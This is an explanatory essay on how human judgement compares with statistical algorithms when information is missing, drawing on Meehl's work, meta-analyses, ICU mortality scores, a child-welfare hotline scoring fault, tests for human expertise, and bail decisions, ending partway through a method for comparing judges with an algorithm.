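# Human judgement and algorithms when information is missing, and when decisions should be left to people

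## The question, and what happens when both sides see the same facts

Doctors, parole boards, lenders and admissions committees have to predict what will happen to a person from incomplete facts. They can use human judgement, weighing the facts in their heads, or an algorithm, meaning any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction or a decision. Algorithms in this sense include both a points score that a nurse adds up on paper and a large language model (an AI system trained on text that answers questions in words). Researchers have compared human judgement with algorithms since the 1920s, mostly under the name "clinical versus statistical prediction". Many people believe that human judgement does better when facts are missing or similar past cases are few, and they give this as a reason to leave such decisions to people.

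Imagine a doctor on a night shift. A man of about 60 has come in with chest pain. He is travelling, and his medical records are in another country. The doctor has his age, his blood pressure, a heart tracing and one blood test. A risk score based on several thousand earlier patients uses those four facts to put his chance of a heart attack within a month at 12%. The doctor thinks the risk is much higher and wants to admit him, but the man wants to go home.

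Everyone would agree that information is missing here. But that could mean any of four things:

- The doctor has facts that the score lacks. The man is grey and sweating, and the score has no box for that. Facts of this sort are the doctor's private information.
- Some facts nobody has. Whether a clot will form next Thursday is not in any record, and no one can find it out tonight.
- Past cases are too few. If the man has a rare heart condition, the thousands of patients behind the score may include three like him. This is the problem of sparse data.
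- The man has wishes that neither the doctor nor the score has taken into account: how much he dreads hospitals, say, or what he would risk to be at his daughter's wedding on Saturday.

These gaps do not all give the doctor an advantage. She might have one when she has private information, but not when nobody has the facts, although people often cite life's unpredictability as if it favoured her. Sparse data makes the score less reliable, but the doctor's experience is also a sample of past cases, and she may never have seen this condition either. The man himself is best placed to say what he wants.

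There are also two separate claims here. The claim about accuracy is that a person will predict or choose better than the algorithm. The claim about legitimacy is that the person is entitled to make the decision, whether or not it is the best one. Someone can think the man is badly wrong about his heart and still think that going home is his decision. And proof that the doctor predicts better than the score would not give her the right to keep him. Evidence about accuracy therefore does little to settle the claim about legitimacy. Accuracy comes first here because researchers can measure it and have done so for a century.

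### What "more accurate" can mean

Probability forecasts can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of a heart attack should go on to have one. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to people who will have the event than to people who won't.

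Suppose 100 patients come in and 20 of them later have heart attacks. A crude score gives everybody the same risk. A doctor sorts the patients into two groups.

| Forecaster | Stated risk | Patients | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Doctor | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Doctor | 30% | 50 | 0 |

The score has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so it is useless for deciding whom to admit. The doctor's numbers are badly off (40% of her "60%" group had heart attacks, and none of her "30% group" did), yet she put all 20 patients in the right half. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who had a heart attack and one who didn't, her ranking is right about 81% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the score, which is no better than chance.

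Which of them is more accurate depends on how accuracy is measured. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over patients, so lower is better. The crude score gets 0.16 and the doctor gets 0.185, so she does worse. But if someone with access to the records relabels her two groups as 40% and 0%, her figure drops to 0.12, well below the crude score's. Poor calibration can often be repaired this way, but relabelling can't split the crude score's single group of 100 into two.

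Comparison is also harder when the forecaster has to say yes or no. A doctor who admits anyone above a 5% risk of heart attack will miss fewer heart attacks than a rule that admits anyone above 15%, but will also admit more healthy people, even if both rank the patients identically. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), which compared such rules with doctors' own diagnoses, attributed the differences mostly to thresholds of this kind. It concluded that the better method for a given condition depends on the benefit of a correct alarm and the harm of a false one. When a study finds that doctors missed fewer cases, the reason may be only that they raise the alarm at a lower level of risk.

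### The record

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the comparison between human judgement and formulas its modern form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He set two rules, which *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates. Both sides must have the same data, and the formula must not get credit for fitting chance patterns in the sample used to build it. Meehl also separated the kind of data from the way of combining it. Both a person and a formula can use human observations, such as a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is "withdrawn", so the comparison is between their ways of combining the facts.

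Meehl found about 20 studies. In every one, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the statistical method did as well as the clinicians or better. (Meehl had originally scored one for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated, and it should have been a tie.)

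The oldest of these comparisons dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men on parole in Illinois, such as their type of offence, age and work history, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that 51% of the men the count marked as likely to violate parole did so. One prison psychiatrist was right about 30% of the men he put in that class, and a second about 51%. Among the men marked as safe, the count was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. Grove and Meehl give the psychiatrists slightly better figures for the safe cases and worse ones for the violators. In both accounts, a count that anyone could do by hand did about as well as trained people, and it gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists left a sizeable share undecided.

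Other early results were more lopsided. In 1941 Wittman scored 343 patients with schizophrenia on 30 items, many of them impressionistic, to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly placed 90% of those who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Across all five outcome groups, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%, even though the staff who predicted the outcomes also helped judge them, which should have favoured the psychiatrists.

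William Grove and colleagues later pooled the literature and published their full report in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's summary, it covered 136 studies on health and human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. The team left out studies in which the two methods judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. They counted a method as better only if its lead was at least equivalent to being right 60% of the time against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even, and 8 favoured the clinicians. Those eight had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they fared against the formula. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar split across 48 predictions. By Recht's account, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were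 level and 10% favoured the clinicians.

These figures strongly support the claim that a decent formula is rarely worse than clinicians. They give weaker support to the claim that it is usually much better, since clinicians matched or beat the formula in just over half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl would use the formula when the two perform equally well, because it generally costs less. That seems fair if cost is the only other consideration, but not if someone has a separate reason for wanting a person to decide, such as the claim about legitimacy.

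The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw a bolder conclusion from the evidence. They write that experts would often do better to ignore most of what they know and hand their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve". Practitioners have mostly disagreed. In the survey *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a majority of the clinicians who combine several kinds of data believed that they made more accurate assessments than a statistical method or an AI system would.

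### What extra facts did for the clinicians

Many of these studies broke Meehl's first ground rule, nearly always in the clinicians' favour. In most of Grove's 136 studies, the clinicians had all the facts the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more facts than the clinicians.

One example is Sarbin's 1943 study, which compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation. The equation used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with an interviewer's notes, tests of interests and personality, further aptitude tests and an eight-page form covering topics such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. Then they met the student. The counsellors did about as well as the equation in predicting women's grades, but worse in predicting men's.

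Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s had a similar advantage. They had access to prisoners' records and rated each prisoner's prospects after meeting him face to face. Dawes and colleagues report that about a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year, and that no rating correlated above .06 with any measure of failure (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached .22. That correlation is also weak, and the comparison covers only the men the board released.

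Part of the reason more facts don't help may be that people treat them as reassurance. The notes *Additional information* describe a 1965 study by Oskamp in which psychologists received a case in instalments. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising. In another experiment from the same notes, judges' accuracy stayed at 17% even when they had all 40 available variables, while their stated confidence rose above 30%. Extra facts can also make predictions less accurate. Hall and colleagues found in 2007 that people predicted basketball results less well when they had the teams' names as well as the performance statistics, presumably because the names made them consider the teams' reputations.

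Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the doctor's extra facts improve the prediction. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, researchers found no association between how sure therapists were and how often they correctly predicted which patients would stop harming themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time. A random forest, a machine-learning method that pools the answers of many small decision trees, was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy.

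The exceptions tend to come from medicine. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies and found that, in the first 24 hours after admission, doctors distinguished patients who would survive from those who would die better than scoring systems did. The study compared them using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a forecaster predicts death for patients who die, divided by the odds that they predict it for patients who live. The doctors' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems, with a plausible range from 1.19 to 3.08. Both were at best moderately accurate.

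This result matters, but it does not show that doctors combine facts better. Dawes and colleagues explain that if clinicians have all the formula's facts and more, and still lose, they must be combining them worse, but if they win, the extra facts may be the reason. In one of the studies where clinicians beat a score, the doctor had examined the patient, taken a history and looked at the X-rays, while the score, APACHE-II, used physiological measurements and chronic illness. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than that sort of judgement at predicting who would leave hospital alive. The exceptions are therefore mainly evidence about the value of information that only the clinicians had. Where both sides had the same facts, Dawes and colleagues report that the results uniformly favoured statistical combination.

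### Why a fixed rule does well

The least obvious reason is consistency. A clinician who sees the same file twice, some weeks apart, may give two different answers, whereas a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolated how much this matters, using 29 clinicians' ratings of patients as psychotic or neurotic. The ratings were all based on score profiles from a long personality questionnaire. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. When he then tested the equations against those diagnoses, each one was more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

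This looks paradoxical, since the equation contains only what the clinician put into it. What it lacks is the clinician's wobble from case to case. Psychologists describe the effect with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₛ²) × √(1 − Rₑ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the truth. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own answers, and is used as the measure of consistency. G is the agreement between those two weighted sums. C covers everything else, and is positive if the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum misses. The imitation of the judge has an accuracy of G × Rₑ. It leaves out both the judge's inconsistency and whatever C contributed.

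If G is .9, Rₑ is .7 and Rₛ is .8, the imitation scores .63, and a judge whose C is zero scores .50. To match the imitation, the judge would need a C of about .29, which means fairly substantial insight beyond the weighted sum. Dawes and colleagues report that studies consistently find the part of judgement not captured by the weighted sum to be unrelated to accuracy. If that holds generally, most of what feels like intuition about the individual case is variation that doesn't improve accuracy.

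*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) collected 35 studies with 52 judgement tasks, from reading biopsy slides to forecasting rain. The imitation beat the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks, but the average gain in correlation was .07, which is not large. The gain was .12 against novices and .03 against experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. For medical experts it was about .01. Correcting for measurement error raises the overall estimate to .23, though on a smaller set of tasks. The uncorrected evidence therefore shows that an imitation would do about as well as an experienced doctor, but not that it would do better.

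People tend to know which facts count and in which direction, but have trouble judging how much weight to give each one. In 1972 Einhorn asked pathologists to rate slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, on nine features and then to rate overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the same pathologists' nine feature ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. Exact weights matter less than one might expect, so even very simple formulas can do well, which becomes important when there are few past cases.

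The remaining reason concerns facts nobody has. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to run into old friends in his first days out of prison. Such events may decide the outcome, but the board can't know about them in advance, and they can't be entered into the formula. Their absence keeps the accuracy of both low, and the best formulas in this literature often reach correlations of only .3 or .4. But a statistical formula already reflects the average effect of such events, because they influenced the past cases too, and its predictions are cautious as a result. A person who builds a story about where this particular man is heading has to guess what those events will be, which seems to make the missing facts more harmful to human predictions.

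### Average scores and single cases

Recht, who writes from a machine learning perspective, thinks the whole record should surprise nobody because the terms of the comparison determine the result. The outcomes must come from a short list, the facts must be machine-readable, and only average performance counts. Under these conditions, he argues, statistical rules win "almost by definition".

The argument goes like this. Each patient i has recorded facts xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a heart attack and 0 otherwise. A forecaster gives a prediction pᵢ, and some function S(p, y) scores it. The forecaster's result is the average of S over all patients. Now sort the patients into groups with identical recorded facts. Since the forecaster has nothing else to go on, everyone in a group should get the same prediction p. If q is the share of the group that had heart attacks, the group's average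 score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This expression no longer contains the individual patients, so the best p depends only on q and the choice of S. With the Brier score, the best p is q itself. Take 200 patients with the same four entries as the man with chest pain, of whom 24 had heart attacks, so q is 12%. A forecast of 12% for all of them scores 0.106. A doctor who says 20% for all of them scores 0.112, which is worse. If she has no information beyond the four entries and says 5% for some patients and 30% for others, she should also expect a worse score than the 12% forecast gets. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that once people agree on the metric, it determines the best procedure.

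The mathematics is correct, but it proves a bit less than "almost by definition" suggests. It shows that some table of rates is unbeatable in hindsight, but not that the hospital's score is close to that table. Somebody has to estimate q from earlier patients, and the estimate will be bad if those patients were few or if the population has since changed. Recht acknowledges this, and notes that medical risk scores may go decades without revision although they lose their value within years. The experiments are still needed because they show that ordinary formulas, even Burgess's pencil tally, get close enough to the ideal to match or beat trained people. The proof also requires both sides to have the same x. If the doctor also notices that the man is sweating, she can distinguish him from other patients with the same score. Meehl's own example was a professor's broken leg, which overrides any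 formula for predicting whether the professor will go to the cinema.

The frequency of an outcome in a group is often the best guide there is to a single case, such as one patient's, including for the person whose case it is. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 that if 80% of some class of delinquents reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't. Grove and Meehl answer this objection successfully with the example of a captive forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers, one with a single live round in six chambers and the other with five. Nobody would say that the odds are irrelevant because the captive will play only once.

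It leaves a harder problem unsolved, as Grove and Meehl accept. A person belongs to many groups at once, and each has its own frequency. Their example is Meehl himself, then 75. His chance of dying within the year starts at the rate for white men of his age, rises when the actuary adds his damaged heart valve, and falls when the actuary adds that he has quit smoking and walks five miles a day. Each figure is correct for its group. Narrower groups resemble the person more closely but contain fewer people, and ten yes-or-no facts are enough to define 1,024 groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl find that unsatisfactory, because stability comes in degrees and there is no definite point at which to stop narrowing the group. So the 12% for the man with chest pain depends on someone's choice of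 four entries as well as on his condition.

Someone also has to choose the scoring function S, which contains all the judgements about which mistakes matter and how much. Recht's derivation takes S as given. Recht worries that officials will choose it with the average in mind, while the people affected care about what happens to them. A hospital that counts deaths within thirty days would choose a different S from a man who would accept a 12% risk to be at a wedding on Saturday, and the derivation works equally well for both.

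## When the person knows something the algorithm does not

In Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula that is usually right about a professor predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight. A colleague then learns that the professor broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they almost never appeared in the data used to build it. The colleague should ignore the formula and predict that the professor will stay at home.

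Both sides of the old dispute accept this, but they disagree about how often real cases resemble it and whether people can tell when one does.

### The price of a false exception

Suppose a rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema, and on ordinary evenings it is wrong 10% of the time. On 2% of evenings he has a broken leg, and the rule is wrong 95% of the time. Over 1,000 evenings, the rule is wrong on 98 of the 980 ordinary ones and 19 of the other 20, a total error rate of 11.7%.

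Suppose a friend can now correct the rule. She notices every broken leg, which cuts the error rate on those evenings to 5%. But she also overrides the rule on 10% of ordinary evenings, for reasons that turn out to have nothing to do with whether he goes, such as his looking tired or the film having bad reviews. The rule would have been right on 90% of the evenings when she did this, so she is wrong on 90% of them.

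| Who predicts | Mistakes on 980 ordinary evenings | Mistakes on 20 broken-leg evenings | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 98 | 19 | 11.7% |
| A friend who overrides only for broken legs | 98 | 1 | 9.9% |
| A friend who also overrides on 10% of ordinary evenings | 176 | 1 | 17.7% |

The friend in the last row knew about every broken leg and still did much worse than the rule. The rate of false overrides at which she would break even is

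f = b × g / [(1 − b) × (1 − 2e)]

Here b is the share of evenings with a broken leg (0.02), g is how much she reduces the error on those evenings (0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90), and e is the rule's error on ordinary evenings (0.10). That gives about 2.3%, or 22 false exceptions for 20 real ones, so nearly half of her overrides must involve an actual broken leg.

She can safely override a poor rule more often. If the rule were wrong on 40% of ordinary evenings, she could override it on 9% of them without doing harm overall, because many of her unjustified overrides would turn out right by luck. Her reasons for overriding it may also be of some use. In general, overriding a yes-or-no prediction reduces mistakes if the rule is wrong more than half the time in the cases she overrides.

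All this treats every mistake as equally bad. The doctor who wants to admit the man with chest pain might think missing a heart attack is as bad as 20 needless admissions. She could then accept many more false exceptions, as long as they were all to admit people.

However, his sweating is a much weaker clue than a broken leg, which is easy to recognise and makes the outcome almost certain. Sweating raises his risk by some amount, and she has to judge how much. A bail judge who watches a defendant in court has the same difficulty. People did this sort of weighing badly when they had the same facts as the formula, and having an extra fact doesn't make them better at it.

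### Doctors and scores in intensive care

Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, proposed that the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much information there is about the context and whether both have it. They also argued that combining their predictions can be more accurate than using either alone. If so, doctors should do best where they can see a lot that a score leaves out, and intensive care is an obvious place to test this.

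The 12 studies in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* fit that expectation, since the doctors' diagnostic odds ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems. For example, suppose a score predicts death for 60 of every 100 patients who die and 40 of every 100 who live. The odds of a death prediction are then 1.5 and 0.67, and dividing the first by the second gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 2.25, which is also the review's summary figure for the scores. Doctors with a ratio 1.92 times as high and the same 40 false alarms would correctly predict about 74 of the 100 deaths, or between 64 and 82 over the review's plausible range for that advantage.

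In seven of the studies, the review could also compare how well doctors and scores ranked patients by risk, and the gap was wider. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the doctors would rate the one who died as higher risk about 85% of the time, and the scores would do so about 63% of the time. *A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* reports that, in one of the 12 studies, clinicians did better than the score for patients at the extremes of risk but worse for those in between. We would expect this if clinicians sometimes see a broken leg at the bedside but most of the other exceptions they see are false, though one study can't establish this.

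The review's searches ended in 2005, so the scores in it are at least two decades old. In later comparisons, doctors have done less well against scores, even though these doctors could also see their patients. *Predicting hospital mortality* (Patrício, Marques and colleagues, 2012) followed 72 intensive-care patients in Porto. The SAPS II score ranked pairs of patients correctly by risk of death 84% of the time, compared with 77% for consultants and 67% for junior doctors. Only 18 of the patients died, so the gap between the score and the consultants could be chance. In emergency departments, *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* found that the mSOFA score predicted deaths significantly better than the doctors, while a shorter version did about as well as they did.

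Machine learning has since overtaken the traditional scores. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review from February 2026, describes a model for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that ranked pairs correctly 87% of the time in a large research database and 84% in Chinese teaching hospitals. *The Prognostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Dhami, Onyeukwu and colleagues, 2025) gathers 15 studies of such models in intensive care. A model that beats an old score may still not beat a doctor at the bedside, and the 87% shouldn't be compared with the doctors' 85%, because the patients were different. But we can infer very little from the figure of 1.92 about how doctors would compare with a current model.

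### A hotline with faulty scores

In the hospital studies, it is hard to tell whether doctors did better than the algorithms because they had extra facts. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions closer to those of an experiment. Staff there decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, their screens showed a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with welfare, criminal justice and other public services. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

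The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the recorded values, so some families' scores had been too low and others' too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals.

The workers had caught many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. Below the top of the scale, an inflated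 score made little visible difference.

They also paid some attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that the correct scores would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

This is good evidence that people can make up for a broken algorithm, but weaker evidence that they would improve on a working one, because most of these comparisons use the tool's own correct score as the standard. The workers could still look up the true records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both probably helped, and wonder whether staff who had only ever worked with the score would do as well.

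### Testing for information the algorithm lacks

Comparing an expert's error rate with an algorithm's can't show whether she has useful information the algorithm lacks, because she may use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two facts, X and U. The algorithm has only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is high or low, and her answers also contain some random error. She can easily be less accurate than the algorithm, yet her predictions contain some information about U that no algorithm limited to X could supply.

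The test they propose works on cases with the same recorded facts:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision she made about its twin.
4. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the coin-tossing many times.
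5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did as well as the real ones.

If the expert relied only on the recorded facts, she had no grounds for treating the twins differently, so swapping their decisions should not change her accuracy on average. If the shuffled decisions almost never do as well as hers, she must have used unrecorded information to tell the twins apart. The test's null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction Ŷ is independent of the outcome Y, given the recorded facts X.

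Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded facts were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard points system, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Patients counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be admitted within 30 days.

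The doctors look unimpressive on the usual measures. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everybody with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

In the test, however, swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical entries changed the number of mistakes in only 44 pairs. In the rest, the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. The swap increased the number of mistakes in 42 of the 44 pairs, because the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well as the real ones.

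So the doctors did have information that the nine entries lacked. For example, they may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't in the score. The test can't rule out that an algorithm with an entry for blood thinners would have matched them. The outcome measure may also be flawed, because urgent treatment happens in hospital, so admitting patients may itself have made them more likely to receive it. Alur and colleagues think this is a minor problem here, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment and the data included later readmissions.

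The person's extra information may also be too limited to help much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could hardly distinguish one patient's risk from another's. They then used the doctors' decisions to refine the prediction in each group. On 724 patients they had set aside for testing, the average squared error was 0.136 with the doctors' decisions and 0.144 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

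They also tried leaving just one of the seven groups to the doctors and automating the other 86% of decisions. This caught 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and needlessly admitted 53.6% of those who didn't, while the doctors' own figures were 99.7% and 77.0%. Simply admitting everybody with a score above 2 gives similar results, about 97% and 57% across the full set of patients. Most of the reduction in needless admissions therefore seems to come from a less cautious threshold, and little from anything the doctors knew. Both approaches also fall short of clinical guidelines, which call for a rule of this kind to catch at least 99% of the patients who need admission.

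### When no two cases are identical

Pairing works with nine simple entries, but no two chest X-rays are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group together cases that look alike to a whole set of models. Within such a group, the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome is at most some small number α, so the models have almost nothing left to offer. If the expert's prediction Ŷ still varies with the outcome Y inside the group, a simple regression on Ŷ will beat every model in the set. Its average squared error there is lower by at least

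4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

One test of this used 500 X-rays that eight models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. All eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, but the radiologists could still tell some of the healthy lungs in this group from the collapsed ones. The first radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in the group who didn't have a collapsed lung, but missed 16% of those who did.

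The gain is smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so this radiologist was right about 107 patients and the models were right about 106. The radiologist's answers help to separate the patients who had a collapsed lung from those who did not, which the eight models' answers can't do because they are the same for every patient in the group. But a hospital that replaced the models' answers with the radiologist's would make only one fewer mistake, and whether it was better off would depend on how bad it is to miss a collapsed lung. The radiologists also saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from reading it differently, not from private information. A majority vote of five other radiologists decided which answers were right, which may have favoured people who had learned to read X-rays the same way.

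### How much the extra information is worth

The size of a person's contribution can be measured by how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of some extra information V, for someone who already has a set of decisions or predictions D, as

value = R(D and V) − R(D)

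where R is the average payoff to someone who draws exactly the right conclusions from what they have. To value a doctor's judgement, let D be the algorithm's prediction and V the doctor's opinion.

The running example is whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet counts as a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 50, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. If an algorithm estimates a 30% chance of rain, the average loss is 30 for leaving the umbrella at home and 35 for taking it, so it is better to leave it. But a person may also be able to see the sky. On 40% of such days the sky is dark and the chance of rain is 60%, and on the rest it is clear and the chance is 10%. If the person takes the umbrella only when the sky is dark, the average loss falls by 16, from 30 to 14.

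But suppose the sky only shifts the chance of rain to 32% or 28%. Taking the umbrella makes sense only if the chance is above one in three, so looking up improves the forecast but is worth nothing, because the best decision stays the same. Likewise, if the doctor would admit anyone with a 12% risk of a heart attack, noticing that the man is sweating won't improve her decision.

These values are upper limits. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar definition, and warns that people may misread information or give it too much or too little weight. People can fall far short of the limit. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. An AI system's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. When people gave their judgements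 after seeing the AI system's prediction, the figure was only 30%, which means they failed to use more than half of the useful information they had.

Radiologists did better in the same work. Their written reports added useful information to the predictions of each of five image models, and each model added useful information to the reports. The outcomes were the results of two blood tests, so this finding didn't depend on other radiologists' opinions.

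### Giving the missing fact to the algorithm

The cinema rule could also include a box for broken legs and predict an evening at home whenever the box is ticked. Its total error would then fall to 9.9%, the same as the friend's if she never made a false exception. A person would still have to notice the broken leg, but would no longer have to decide when to overrule the rule. Meehl distinguished between collecting facts and combining them, and this change leaves people to collect the facts, which they are good at.

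A formula can include even a person's overall impression. In 2017 Detsky and colleagues asked doctors and nurses in five intensive care units to predict what would happen to 303 patients. According to the American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes*, a model that included these predictions was significantly more accurate than one that used only objective clinical facts. It better predicted death in hospital, death within six months, and whether patients would return to where they had lived before.

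This doesn't always work. The emergency doctors' decisions about bleeding patients brought no clear improvement, and neither did the therapists' predictions about self-harm. This may be partly because of how they gave their opinions. A decision to admit conveys little if doctors admit 86% of patients, whereas a stated probability could have distinguished the patients they were worried about from those they admitted as a precaution. Written notes would convey even more. Alur and colleagues show that their method extends to free text if a model can turn the text into calibrated predictions. Language models make that more practical because they can read emergency notes as written.

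A new box is only useful if there are enough past cases to show what a tick in it means. If a man has a broken leg on 2% of evenings, a year of records contains about seven examples, and many exceptions are far rarer. When the effect is as obvious as a broken leg's, someone can write it into the rule by hand. The effect of sweating is less obvious, but sweating is common enough for a hospital to start recording it for every patient with chest pain and find out how much it adds to the score. Until then, the doctor has to decide whether sweating is a good enough reason to disregard the 12%.

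## What people do when they can overrule an algorithm

Courts, hospitals and admissions offices that use algorithms usually let a person make the final decision, because the person may know something the algorithm doesn't. Some people do, such as the emergency doctors who treated bleeding patients, but wrongly overriding the algorithm too often can cancel out the benefit. To find out whether people override algorithms in the right cases, researchers have to compare what happened after the overrides with what would have happened without them, but they often have data on only one of the two.

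### Outcomes that a decision hides

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a released defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, both of which count as misconduct, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, where outcomes are known for only some cases because of an earlier decision.

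Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 out of 100 defendants but agree on releasing only 70, and the judge's decisions stand. Of the 80 people she releases, 12 (15%) commit misconduct, including 8 of the 70 whom the algorithm would also have released. She jails the other 10 whom the algorithm would have released. If all 10 would have behaved well, the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 10% (8 out of 80). If none would have, it would have been 22.5% (18 out of 80). The judge's 15% lies between these rates, so the court's records can't show whether she or the algorithm chose better.

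Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. By assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail, they could narrow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm only to between 0% and 98%.

The court's rota gave them a way round this. Judges take turns to cover shifts around the clock, so among defendants who arrive at the same time, it is mostly luck who gets which judge. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar people, and the lenient judges' results give a good idea of what the people in jail would have done. The method has four steps:

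1. Take all the defendants with risk scores up to some cutoff, whom the algorithm would release if it used that cutoff.
2. For each judge, work out what share of these defendants she released, and what share of those she released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free.
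4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff where both release the same share of all defendants.

The result for each judge is

ΔM = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

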